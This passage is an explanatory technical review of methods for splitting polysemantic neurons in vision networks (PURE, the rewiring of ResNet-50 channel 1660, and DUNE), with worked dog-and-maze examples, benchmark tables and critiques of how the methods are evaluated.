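The activation is 6 for both images, so it does not distinguish them. The contribution vectors, (3, 2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3, 2, 1), are very different. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Here, the products of the matching entries add up to 1, because only brightness is above zero in both vectors. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, √14 × √14 = 14, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.07.

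PURE computes such a vector for each of the neuron's 100 top images and groups the vectors with k-means, usually into two clusters. The centre of each cluster represents one virtual neuron. To decide which virtual neuron is active on a new image, PURE computes the image's contribution vector and picks the nearest centre. Suppose the two vectors in the table are the centres, and the new image shows a dog in bright snow beside a fence, with contributions (2, 2, 0, 1, 2) and an activation of 7. Its vector is 1.7 from the dog centre and 4.4 from the maze centre, so PURE assigns the image to the dog neuron.

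This takes slightly more computation than comparing activations, because computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network. The network's outputs don't change, because PURE only labels activations that the network has already computed.

### Contributions compared with activations

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on neurons in the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-50, it separated many of the neurons they had identified as polysemantic into groups that are easy to name. One neuron's images divided into lipsticks and boars, and another's into printed letters and orcas. Neuron 915 responded to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs. These examples show that the method can work, but Dreyer and colleagues chose them because they were highly polysemantic or easy to separate. In a random sample of five neurons, they judged three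 to be polysemantic, and PURE separated two of those three well.

For a systematic comparison, they sorted each neuron's top 100 images by the contribution vectors, by the activations of the whole layer (as O'Mahony and colleagues had done), and by DINOv2 embeddings of the cropped images, which served as an example of nearly ideal visual sorting. To find the crops, they traced the neuron's peak activation back to the pixels with LRP, smoothed the result and kept the area where it exceeded 1% of its maximum. They then scored each sorting with the CLIP-distance test.

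Contribution vectors gave better-separated clusters than activations in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. In ResNet-101, where the comparison covered all three ways of sorting images into two clusters, contribution vectors came close to DINOv2. This is a good result for PURE, which uses only numbers from the network under study.

More clusters also made the crops within each cluster more alike, but the average distance between clusters often fell. Dreyer and colleagues took this fall as a sign that most neurons are fairly monosemantic. But the distance would also fall for a neuron with exactly two meanings. Suppose 50 of its crops show dogs and 50 show mazes, and that two crops are on average 10 apart if they show different concepts and 6 apart if they show the same one. With two clusters, one for each concept, the average distance between clusters is 10. With four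 equal clusters, two for each concept, it falls to about 8.7, because a third of the pairs of crops from different clusters now show the same concept.

Dreyer and colleagues also ran an experiment without clustering. For each neuron, they took the top 50 images, which make 1,225 pairs, and measured the distance between the two images in each pair in CLIP's embedding space. They then compared these distances with the distances between the images' contribution vectors and between their activations. In all three networks, CLIP's distances correlated better with the distances between contribution vectors than with those between activations.

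Neuron 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon, shows why. Its top images include aeroplanes and boats, which have nothing to do with the neuron's response but strongly activate other neurons in the layer. Suppose the layer had only three neurons, which respond to horizon vegetation, aeroplanes and boats respectively. A photograph of an airfield might give the activations (5, 6, 0) and one of a harbour (5, 0, 6). Their cosine similarity is 0.41, so a clustering algorithm could easily separate them. But if leaves contribute 3 and a horizontal edge contributes 2 to the vegetation neuron's activation in both photographs, its contribution vectors are identical.

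The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the neuron's weights and how much from focusing on the relevant part of the image. The layer's activations covered the full image, including the aeroplane. A fairer comparison would use those activations only at the position where the neuron responded most, which might also exclude the aeroplane. Dreyer and colleagues did not test this.

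*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) isolates the effect of the weights more directly, in the language model GPT-2 small. Foote multiplied each neuron's inputs by its weights, which gives nearly the same quantity as PURE's contributions, and clustered the results with a distance threshold instead of a fixed number of clusters. Including the weights reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73, compared with clustering the same inputs without them. These distances come from the same representations that formed the clusters, so they do not show whether people would find the groups clearer.

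### Where the sorting goes wrong

Both kinds of sorting have trouble when many of a neuron's top images come from one ImageNet class. In ResNet-50, activation clustering put most of the images from the dominant class in one cluster and everything else in the other. This happened for neuron 143, where the class was "custard apple", and neuron 385, where it was "shoji", a Japanese paper screen. Activation clustering also failed for neuron 1147, whose top images came from so many classes that few of the images had similar activations, and the clusters were mostly noise.

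PURE made the first kind of mistake on neurons 614 and 1055, where the dominant classes were "lacewing", an insect with transparent, veined wings, and "buckeye", a shiny brown nut. Images within each class had almost identical contribution vectors, so k-means produced clusters that did not match the visual groups CLIP found. If a neuron responded to veined patterns in general, for example, a tight cluster of lacewings could make it appear to have separate meanings for lacewings and leaves. Limiting the number of top images per class would be a simple way to check whether a split reflects the neuron or only the choice of images.

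Choosing the wrong number of clusters causes a different kind of error. Neuron 141, like neuron 1177, seems to have three meanings, so two clusters cannot separate them. At least one of the virtual neurons is still polysemantic, but a user who trusts the split may no longer expect it to be. Conversely, neuron 160 responds only to seashores but is still split into two virtual neurons, which both respond to seashores. Someone has to inspect the two groups to catch this mistake, but it is easy to see because they look alike.

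Dreyer and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to five clusters, but each time they used the same number for every neuron, and they did not propose a way to choose it. The threshold that O'Mahony and colleagues used and the clustering algorithm in *DUNE* both let the number vary between neurons, but they still require a choice of settings. A small change in a threshold can turn one concept into two, as happened with the scuba divers.

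PURE can be right when it disagrees with CLIP. For the neuron that seems to detect triangles in toy windmills and dogs' ears, the contribution vectors are probably a better guide than CLIP. But the same CLIP-based score cannot both measure how well PURE works and show when CLIP is wrong. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they treated CLIP's embeddings as ideal indicators of what people can interpret. Their evaluation involved no human participants, and they suggest human feedback or controlled settings for future work. In a controlled setting, researchers could, for example, give one neuron in a small network two known meanings and count how many images end up in the wrong cluster.

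### Mixing that starts further down

Looking back only one layer works if the concepts are still separate in that layer. In the example with the dog and the maze, fur and corridor lines arrived through different inputs. Suppose instead that a single lower neuron responded to both dogs and corridors and contributed 5 in each image, while brightness contributed 1. The contribution vector would be (5, 1) for both images, so no clustering algorithm could tell the two images apart.

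This is a realistic concern. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a circuit is only as interpretable as its units, which may be polysemantic too, and they suggest clustering full circuits as a further step. That might separate the dog from the maze two or three layers down, but comparing more layers would also bring in more irrelevant differences between images of the same concept, such as the direction the dog is facing.

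Failing to find separate clusters is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic. The concepts may have merged earlier, or the neuron may have a second meaning that is too rare to appear among the top images. Foote found a neuron in GPT-2 small whose main behaviour was almost 50 times as common as its second, so a sample of 100 would contain only about two examples of the second. Foote included any example that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, up to a limit of 100, to avoid seeing only the most extreme ones.

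### Using a virtual neuron

Dreyer and colleagues formed the clusters from the top 100 images and judged them on crops from the same images. They explain how to assign a new image to a virtual neuron, but they do not report how often the assignment is right. A simple test would be to form the clusters from half of the top images, then assign the other half and, separately, images that activate the neuron less.

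The weaker responses matter because, as Oikarinen and Weng found, they account for most of a channel's effect. PURE also has no category for "neither". In the example, fur, snout, lines and angles might contribute nothing for a picture of a bright, empty sky, while brightness contributes 2. The contribution vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) is equally far from both centres, but the nearest-centre rule still labels the image a dog or a maze. Setting a maximum distance beyond which an image gets no label would avoid this.

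An image that contains both concepts is harder to handle. If a dog stands in a maze, the contributions might be (3, 2, 3, 2, 1) and the activation 11. This vector too is equally far from both centres. Whichever label PURE chooses, it assigns the whole activation to one virtual neuron, even though the contribution vector shows that the dog and the maze contributed 5 each.

The label also limits what researchers can do with a virtual neuron. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that such a split can classify the active concept but is not part of the network, which makes feature visualisation difficult or even impossible. Visualising the maze neuron would require raising the activation while keeping the contribution vector close to the centre of the maze cluster. Dreyer and colleagues did not try this and used only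 dataset images. *DUNE* makes the same criticism of concept vectors, but the criticism fits them less well because O'Mahony and colleagues did produce such visualisations.

Editing is limited for a similar reason. A researcher could set the original neuron to zero whenever PURE assigns an image to the maze circuit, but in an image with both concepts this would also remove the dog's contribution. With real subunits, researchers can switch off one and leave the other active.

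PURE could quickly show the reviewer of the pneumonia network that a neuron responds to lettering as well as to hazy shadows. It would be less reliable for explaining a particular patient's result. On a film with both, the shadow might contribute 4 to the neuron's activation and the lettering 3. If the film's contribution vector is closer to the shadow centre, PURE labels the whole activation of 7 "shadow", and the reviewer could wrongly conclude that the lettering did not contribute.

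## Channel 1660: rewiring one channel into two

PURE attaches a label to an activation that the network has already computed. Hesse and colleagues instead rewire the network so that it computes a separate activation for each concept. Feature visualisation works directly on the new units. Their main example is channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

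### Channels that matter to two classes

The method starts from ImageNet's class labels instead of a channel's top images. A channel is a candidate for splitting if it is relevant to at least two classes. Hesse and colleagues measure this using the class's logit, the score the network gives the class before converting scores into probabilities. They multiply the channel's activation by the gradient of the logit, sum the products over all image positions, and divide by the total for all channels in the layer. The channel counts as relevant to a class if its share is above 3% on more than 75% of the class's training images. The 3% threshold is strict, since an equal share among 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%.

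A channel can be relevant to two classes without being polysemantic. One that detects dog heads, for example, may matter to several breeds. Like Dreyer and colleagues in PURE, Hesse and colleagues assume that unrelated concepts reach a channel through different lower channels. To find out whether this happens, they compute an average relevance vector (ARV) for each class. The ARV is essentially the contribution vector from PURE, averaged over all of the class's training images, including those to which the channel responds only weakly.

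They call the channel polysemantic for two classes if the two vectors point in sufficiently different directions:

cosine similarity (ARV of class 1, ARV of class 2) < 0.5

If the dog image and the maze image from the worked example are typical of their classes, the vectors are (3, 2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3, 2, 1), and their similarity is 0.07, far below the threshold. For channel 1660, the similarity between "digital clock" and "cauliflower" is 0.47, just below the threshold. Brightness would have to contribute about 3.4 to each image, instead of 1, for the dog-and-maze neuron to reach 0.47. Clocks and cauliflowers therefore activate channel 1660 partly through the same lower channels.

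Hesse and colleagues chose all three thresholds by hand. They chose 0.5 by comparing ARV similarity with label similarity in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, for every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel. When ARV similarity was below 0.5, almost all pairs had labels with very different meanings. The threshold is therefore unlikely to split a channel that detects dogs in general. It could more easily split a channel that detects a shape common to unrelated objects, such as the triangles in toy windmills and dogs' ears, because WordNet places windmills far from dogs.

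### Two concept channels and a residual

Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer just before the one that contains the polysemantic channel. The new layer copies all the other channels and replaces the polysemantic one with three: one for each concept and a residual channel. All three start with the original channel's incoming weights, and the method then cuts some connections by setting their weights to zero. In the example, the dog channel loses its connection to a lower channel if

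ρ × average contribution for mazes > average contribution for dogs

The maze channel follows the same rule with the classes swapped. The factor ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the dog channel loses the inputs that contribute more than twice as much for mazes as for dogs. The residual channel keeps only the connections that both concept channels keep.

Corridor lines and right angles contribute nothing for dogs, so the dog channel loses them. The maze channel loses fur and snout. Brightness contributes equally to both, so all three channels keep it:

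| Channel | Weights (fur, snout, corridor lines, right angles, brightness) | Dog | Maze | Dog in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Dog channel | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.5) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Maze channel | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog + maze − residual | | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Both concept channels include brightness, so adding them would count it twice. The residual channel corrects this with a weight of −1 in the sum. For the dog image, 6 + 1 − 1 recovers the original 6. For the dog in a maze, both concept channels are active, whereas PURE would have assigned the whole activation of 11 to one concept.

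The network has to take this sum before ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the neuron has a sixth input, a sofa detector with a weight of −1, which outputs 2 for the dog image and 0 for the maze. This lowers the neuron's activation for the dog image from 6 to 4. The maze channel keeps the sofa connection and the dog channel loses it, because the connection contributes 0 for the maze and −2 for the dog image. For the dog image, the dog, maze and residual channels then output 6, −1 and 1, and 6 + (−1) − 1 gives the correct value of 4. If ReLU had already changed the −1 to 0, the result would be 5.

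ResNet-50 also has a shortcut that adds the input of the last group of layers to the convolution's output before the final ReLU. The method divides only the convolution's weights, so anything that reaches channel 1660 through the shortcut stays mixed. Hesse and colleagues do not discuss how much reaches the channel this way.

### Clocks and cauliflowers after the split

Hesse and colleagues used the training images to split the channels and ImageNet's validation images to test the result. On validation images of digital clocks, the first new channel's activations had nearly the same distribution as channel 1660's, while the second was mostly inactive. On images of cauliflowers, the reverse was true.

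Hesse and colleagues visualised the channels' features with a method called MACO. The picture for channel 1660 contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of digital clocks. The two concepts were more clearly separated in the pictures for the new channels, although faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's picture. Hesse and colleagues suggest these patterns come from connections the two channels still share. This is a single example, and they did not ask other people to judge the pictures.

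They also measured how strongly the new channels respond relative to the original one, averaged over all the polysemantic channels in the layer:

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The paper's text swaps the −9% and −21% in its table, but the table's values fit the arithmetic better. The two concept channels minus the residual should equal the original activation, so each row should total 100%. The table's rows total 105% and 104%, while the swapped values would give 93% and 116%.

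On average, each new channel responds mainly to its own concept. But Hesse and colleagues do not report how many channels they averaged or how much the results varied, so some channels may have split much less cleanly. They also left out images in which the original channel's share of the class score was 3% or less, because the percentages mean little when the concept is absent.

The way ρ is chosen also makes a good result more likely. For each split, the method tests different values of ρ and keeps the one that makes the matching channel's activation largest relative to the other's, ignoring the sign. The validation images are new, but the test measures nearly the same quantity that the method has already maximised.

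### Above 100% and below zero

In a clean split with nothing shared, the matching channel would be at 100% and the other at 0%. The reported deviations from these values are linked because the residual is near zero, which means the two concept channels have to add up to about 100%. If one is negative, the other has to exceed 100%.

Negative weights produce this pattern, as in the sofa example. On the dog image, the dog channel's activation was 6, or 150% of the original activation of 4, and the maze channel's was −1, or −25%. The sofa reduced the neuron's response to the dog image, but the rule assigned this reduction to the maze channel. Someone who examined only the dog channel would therefore overestimate how strongly such images activate the original neuron.

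Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied what negative weights do in vision networks. ReLU discards negative values, so they argue that networks learn these weights to handle images that excite and inhibit a channel at once, rather than to output large negative numbers. A banana detector, for example, might need negative weights to keep it from firing at a duck's bill, which has a similar colour and shape. Under superposition, negative weights may also cancel interference from unrelated features. Rewiring can put an excitation and the inhibition that cancels it into different channels, which would make both channels harder to interpret than the original circuit.

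The −9% and the −21% would also be hard to name. Hamblin and colleagues showed people the images that most excited a unit and asked them to predict which images inhibited it. People could learn to do this for the first layer of InceptionV1 but not for later layers, where the two sets of images seemed unrelated.

The displaced inhibition matters when someone removes a channel. Suppose the reviewer of the pneumonia network splits a neuron into a lettering channel and a shadow channel, and the percentages match the average for the second concept. On a film with only a shadow, the lettering channel is at −21% and the shadow channel is at 125%. If she deletes the lettering channel, the neuron's response to the shadow rises by about a quarter. The network may then diagnose pneumonia more often, even in patients whose films had no lettering.

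The cutting rule might also explain why the rows add up to 105% and 104%. Suppose a lower channel contributes −1 for dogs and −1 for mazes. With ρ at 0.5, the rule compares −0.5 with −1 and cuts the connection from the dog channel, then does the same for the maze channel. The residual channel doesn't keep the connection either, so this inhibition disappears and the remaining parts total more than the original activation. As Hesse and colleagues write the rule, the rewired network would not always give the same output as the original, although they say it does. They report no comparison of the two networks' outputs or accuracy that would settle this.

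### Dependence on class labels

The percentages describe only images from the two classes used for each split, and the new channels may behave differently on ImageNet's other 998 classes. For example, the dog-and-maze neuron might also have an input for printed text, with a weight of 1. Neither dogs nor mazes activate this input, so the rule leaves it in all three channels. If a poster raises the input to 6 and activates nothing else, the dog channel, the maze channel and the residual all output 6. The sum is still correct, but both concept channels respond to posters as strongly as to their own concepts.

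Hesse and colleagues consider the residual channel too weak to need an explanation. It is indeed close to zero on images from the two classes, but on the poster it is as active as the original neuron. The low value on the two classes also does not prove that the concepts share few inputs. If ρ is close to 1, the rule assigns an input entirely to one concept even when it contributes only slightly more to that concept than to the other. In *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, which introduces a label-free successor called ELUDe (renamed DUNE in a later version), Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) count the residual channel as a drawback because people cannot interpret it.

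Hesse and colleagues split each channel into only two concepts. They suggest applying the method repeatedly when there are more, but did not test this. For the neuron that responds to dogs, mazes and text, the first split would leave text in all three new channels, and each would need a further split. The number of pairs of classes to compare also grows quickly, reaching ten for a channel that is relevant to five classes.

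The researchers worked on the last convolutional layer partly for simplicity and partly because they expected its concepts to be easier to separate. Class labels suit this layer, where a channel may respond to objects such as clocks or cauliflowers. In an earlier layer, a channel that mixes fur with stripes might be relevant to dozens of classes, many containing both textures, so each ARV would average the two. The same happens in the last layer when one class contains both concepts, such as the shopfronts and rows of vegetables in "grocery store".

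The reliance on labels is a particular problem for the pneumonia network, which might have only two classes, "pneumonia" and "healthy". If a channel raises the pneumonia score in response to both hazy shadows and lettering, it is relevant to only one class, so it isn't a candidate for splitting. The reviewer could instead collect films that have either lettering or a shadow, but not both, and use these two groups in place of the classes. But she would already have to suspect that the network responds to the lettering.

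## DUNE: exact subunits in DINOv2

DUNE, short for "disentangling units with no error", builds real subunits, as the rewiring of channel 1660 does, but it finds the groups by clustering, so nobody has to label images or suspect a particular mixture in advance. The subunits' outputs also add up to the original neuron's output for every possible input, without a residual channel. In *DUNE*, Bağcı and colleagues, including Hesse, tested the method mainly on DINOv2-B/14, a mid-sized DINOv2 model that cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

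Bağcı and colleagues split the 768 outputs of the last linear layer in the model's twelfth and final block. Each output is a weighted sum of 3,072 units below it. The block adds the outputs to its running total, so these outputs have no privileged basis. The 3,072 units may line up better with concepts because they come straight after a nonlinear function that acts on each of them separately. DUNE sorts by those units, which could be part of why it works, although the researchers do not test this explanation.

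### Finding the groups

DUNE first collects the tokens that activate a neuron most. A token is the list of numbers DINOv2 uses to represent one patch of an image. To save memory, Bağcı and colleagues kept two random tokens from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in total. For each neuron, they then took the 400,000 tokens with the highest activations, roughly 15% of those kept. PURE used only 100 images per neuron, so DUNE has a better chance of finding a second concept that activates the neuron only moderately.

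The method then computes a contribution vector for each token, as PURE does for each image, and scales it to length 1. In the example with the dog and the maze, the dog's vector (3, 2, 0, 0, 1) has a length of about 3.74, so it becomes (0.80, 0.53, 0, 0, 0.27). A dog whose contributions are all half as large produces the same scaled vector. The clusters therefore depend on the relative contributions of the inputs rather than their overall size.

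Next, the HDBSCAN algorithm finds clusters where many vectors lie close together and leaves out stray vectors. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Some of DINOv2's neurons gave a single cluster, and DUNE leaves these neurons whole. Others gave several, sometimes eight or more. For each cluster, DUNE averages the vectors, giving more weight to those that clearly belong, and scales the average to length 1.

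The number of clusters still depends on the settings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the settings to get about eight units per neuron, to match the sparse autoencoders in their comparison. With 60,000 tokens per neuron instead of 400,000, the average was about four. With 400,000 tokens and a minimum cluster size of 750 instead of 1,000, it was about eleven. A split into eight subunits is therefore not evidence that a neuron has eight meanings.

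### Dividing the weights

Each cluster becomes a subunit. DUNE goes through the neuron's inputs one at a time and compares how large a part each plays in the different clusters. An input's score for a cluster is the size of its entry in the cluster's average vector, ignoring the sign. A group of subunits wins the input if

ρ × lowest score in the group > highest score outside the group

The margin ρ lies between 0 and 1. The subunits in the smallest group that meets the condition share the weight equally. If no group meets it, all the subunits do. Suppose an input scores 0.6 for dogs, 0.5 for wolves and 0.1 for mazes, and ρ is 0.5. The dog subunit doesn't meet the condition alone, because 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3, which is less than the wolf score of 0.5. The dog and wolf subunits meet it together, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, which is more than the maze score of 0.1. Each gets half the weight, and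 the maze subunit gets none. For each neuron, DUNE tries 20 values of ρ and keeps the one that best separates each subunit's response to its own cluster from the other subunits' responses.

In the dog-and-maze neuron, fur and snout go to the dog subunit, and corridor lines and right angles go to the maze subunit. Brightness scores 0.27 for both, so each subunit gets half of its weight of 0.5:

| Unit | Weights (fur, snout, corridor lines, right angles, brightness) | Dog | Maze | Dog in a maze |
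|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Dog subunit | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0.25) | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Maze subunit | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.25) | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Sum | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5) | 6 | 6 | 11 |

Many neurons also add a constant, called a bias. DUNE gives each subunit a share of the bias equal to its average share of the weights. The dog subunit has all of two weights, none of two others and half of the fifth, an average of 0.5, so it gets half the bias. Because the subunits' weights and biases add up to the original neuron's, their outputs add up to its output. The network sums them before it applies any nonlinear function.

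DUNE ignores the sign of a contribution, which affects which subunit receives inhibition. In the earlier example, a sofa detector lowered the neuron's activation for the dog image from 6 to 4, and the rule for channel 1660 assigned the detector's connection to the maze channel. DUNE assigns it to the dog subunit, because the sofa detector contributes to the dog's vector but not to the maze's. If brightness stays shared, the subunits output 3.5 and 0.5, which add up to 4. DUNE should therefore keep inhibition with the excitation it cancels more often than the earlier rule did. This follows from the formula, but Bağcı and colleagues do not measure it.

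A concept that forms no cluster of its own is still a problem. The printed-text input from the earlier poster example is assigned to neither group, so each subunit gets half its weight and outputs 3 for the poster. In the pneumonia network, lettering that appears on only a few films might form no cluster, and its effect would then spread over subunits with names like "hazy shadow". The reviewer could lower the minimum cluster size, but this would also produce more small, meaningless clusters.

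### Three scores for a unit

Bağcı and colleagues judge the subunits in three ways. The C-Score, short for coherence score, measures how similar a unit's top images are to the network itself. For each of the unit's 100 most activating validation images, they take the layer's original list of 768 numbers at the position where the unit peaked. They then average the cosine similarities over all pairs of images, giving more weight to images with higher activations:

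C-Score = sum of (*w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ × similarity of *i* and *j*) / sum of (*w*ᵢ × *w*ⱼ)

Both sums run over all pairs of different images, and *w* is the unit's activation, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For three images that activate the unit equally and have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the result is 0.5, or 50 on the paper's scale.

LLM Rank uses three vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-30B, Gemma-3-27B and InternVL3-14B, as judges. Each judge compares two grids, each showing the nine images that most activate one unit, and picks the more coherent grid. A grid counts as coherent if most of its images share something a person could name, such as an object, colour or texture. The majority decides, and the judges compare every pair twice, with the positions swapped. A method's rank depends on its win rate against all the others.

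SIM@1, the simulation score, measures how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. For each unit, Bağcı and colleagues choose the concept that fits best on one set of images. On other images, a second image-and-text model estimates how strongly the concept is present, and the score is the correlation between this estimate and the unit's activation. Unlike the other two scores, it covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The method follows Oikarinen and Weng, but uses one concept per unit instead of a weighted sum of concepts.

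### Monosemanticity and faithfulness compared

Methods that split a layer into more monosemantic units often lose some of the original information. The table compares DUNE with SAEs on DINOv2-B/14. The SAE variants differ mainly in how they keep most features at zero or choose the features' directions. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet images that the network classifies correctly when the units' combined output replaces the original layer. R² is the share of the variation in the original activations that the units reproduce.

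| Units | Judges' win rate | C-Score | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 42.8% | 36.2 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 27.3% | 22.6 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 52.7% | 50.6 | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 49.2% | 52.1 | 82.1% | 88.7% |
| Archetypal SAE | 55.8% | 51.6 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 57.0% | 56.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 66.9% | 64.9 | 84.3% | 100% |

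The JumpReLU SAE reproduced the layer almost perfectly, but its units were less coherent than the original neurons. The other SAEs produced more coherent units but lost between 1.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. DUNE lost no accuracy and had the highest C-Score. It also raised SIM@1 from 10.5 for the original neurons to 34.1. But that score corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, so the best single concept explains only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation, and a unit's name predicts its behaviour rather poorly.

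The trade-off is only a tendency, since Matching Pursuit had both the highest C-Score and the highest R² of the four more coherent SAEs. The drop in accuracy also varies between networks. On a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels, no SAE lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points, although the Archetypal SAE reproduced only 80% of the variation. Even equal accuracy does not show that the network gives the same answers, because new mistakes on some images can offset corrections on others.

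The judges also preferred Semi-NMF to DUNE. This older technique writes the activations as sums of learned directions with no negative amounts. On DINOv2-B/14, it won 78.1% of its comparisons and DUNE won 66.9%, with 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. A different measure gave almost the opposite result. When Bağcı and colleagues used CLIP to compare the top 30 images of each unit, DUNE's were the most alike (68.0), while Semi-NMF's were less alike (55.9) than those of the original neurons (59.9). Perhaps Semi-NMF's units are coherent for the top nine images, which the judges saw, but less so for the rest. No people rated the units, so it isn't clear which measure to believe.

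DUNE's lead also depends on the number of units. With about four units per neuron, DUNE came fourth with the judges, behind three SAEs, and its SIM@1 of 28.6 was lower than that of all four SAEs tested. When the SAEs had sixteen units per neuron and DUNE had about eleven, DUNE came first with the judges and had the highest SIM@1.

Results for other networks were also mixed. The judges ranked DUNE first on the smaller DINOv2-S but third on the larger DINOv2-L. It did worst on ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network, where it had the highest C-Score but a SIM@1 of only 18.5, compared with 18.2 for the original neurons and 33.0 for Matching Pursuit. The ResNets that PURE and the rewiring method split are more like ConvNeXtV2 than DINOv2, which suggests that DUNE's DINOv2 results may not carry over to them.

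### Random splits and repeated runs

Splitting neurons into smaller units might make them look more coherent even if the weights are grouped arbitrarily. To check this, Bağcı and colleagues split each neuron's weights into random groups instead of clusters. With eight units per neuron, the random subunits had a C-Score of 35.7, slightly below the original neurons' 36.2, and a SIM@1 of 13.4. DUNE's subunits had a C-Score of 64.9 and a SIM@1 of 34.1, so the clustering accounts for nearly all of the gain.

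The effect of the clustering algorithm is less clear. K-means had a much lower C-Score than HDBSCAN (52.7 against 64.9) and the judges ranked it lower, but its SIM@1 was slightly higher (35.6 against 34.1). Another variant clustered the layer's activations instead of the contributions and used the cluster centres as directions. Its C-Score was about 80, well above DUNE's, but its SIM@1 was only 25.7. The C-Score measures similarity among the same activations that formed these clusters, so it favours this variant. A high C-Score alone is therefore weak evidence that a unit's concept predicts its behaviour.

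Bağcı and colleagues also ran each method three times and matched the units from different runs as closely as possible. The matched units had an average similarity of 91.66% for DUNE, 86.85% for the Archetypal SAE, a variant designed for stability, and 81% for the TopK SAE. But the SAEs started each run from different random weights, while DUNE has no random start. It repeated the same calculation on identical data, so only small numerical differences in the clustering could change its result.

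The matching rules also differed. An SAE unit in one run could match any unit in another, while a DUNE subunit could match only subunits from the same neuron. This limits the choice but also gives every DUNE run the same 768 starting points. DUNE lost points when the number of subunits differed between runs. The result shows that repeating the analysis will give much the same subunits, but not that a different sample of images would, which matters more to a hospital with its own patients. Bağcı and colleagues built DUNE from three different samples of tokens, so they could make that comparison.

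### Removing objects from captions

Bağcı and colleagues also tested the effect of changing subunits in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images and describes them in text. They split neurons in its image network and tried to remove one object at a time from its captions. The test covered 37 kinds of object with 80 photographs each, giving 2,960 image-concept pairs. They dropped five pairs because the original caption did not mention the object.

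For a photograph with a dog, the researchers asked the model whether it showed a dog. They estimated how much each subunit pushed the answer from "No" towards "Yes" by multiplying its activation by the gradient. They then changed the subunits with the largest effects and asked for a new caption. A language model judged whether the caption still mentioned the dog, and a word search counted how many of the other objects remained.

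They combined the two rates by multiplying them, and called the result utility. A perfect edit would score 100. They tried 45 settings, which varied how many units they changed and whether they switched them off or pushed them to other values. The best setting for each method gave:

| Units | Concept removed | Other objects kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 55.4% | 41.3% | 22.9 |
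| Archetypal SAE | 45.0% | 46.0% | 20.7 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 47.7% | 59.9% | 28.6 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5% | 64.0% | 30.4 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 52.9% | 60.4% | 31.9 |
| DUNE | 69.1% | 56.3% | 38.9 |

DUNE did best, but 31% of the captions still mentioned the object, and 44% of the other objects disappeared. Its best setting also switched off every subunit that favoured "Yes", however slightly, rather than a single dog unit. The test selected subunits by their effect on the answer, not by name, so it doesn't show that someone could pick the right ones from their labels.

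Some of the new captions replaced the object with something else. One caption had a bird in place of the dog, and another described a train as a tractor on a gravel path. Both count as successful removals. Such an edit could mislead a reviewer, because a changed answer might come from a new mistake rather than from the missing cue.

DUNE's exactness helped most before any edit. When the Archetypal SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, 9.1% of the captions lost the target object and only 79.8% of the other objects remained. With DUNE, the figures were 0.9% and 97.1%, almost the same as for the unmodified model. A researcher who edits a DUNE subunit can therefore attribute the change to the edit rather than to reconstruction error.

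### What an exact sum proves

Exactness is not evidence that the subunits are meaningful, since any way of dividing the weights gives subunits that add up to the original neuron. The dog-and-maze neuron could also be split into one unit with the weights for fur and corridor lines, and another with the weights for snout, right angles and brightness. Each unit would output 3 for the dog image and 3 for the maze. The outputs would still add up to 6 for each image, but neither unit's output would distinguish the dog from the maze.

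Researchers who decompose a whole network's weights require more than an exact sum. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) also trains the parts so that only a few are needed for each input, and penalises unnecessarily complicated parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for the same properties with a different method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the parts that matter for an input should produce the right output no matter which of the other parts are removed. DUNE does not guarantee this. Deleting the maze subunit on the dog image lowers the neuron's activation from 6 to 5.5, and the same could happen in hundreds of neurons at once. A direct test would be to keep only the subunits that fit each image and measure the network's accuracy.

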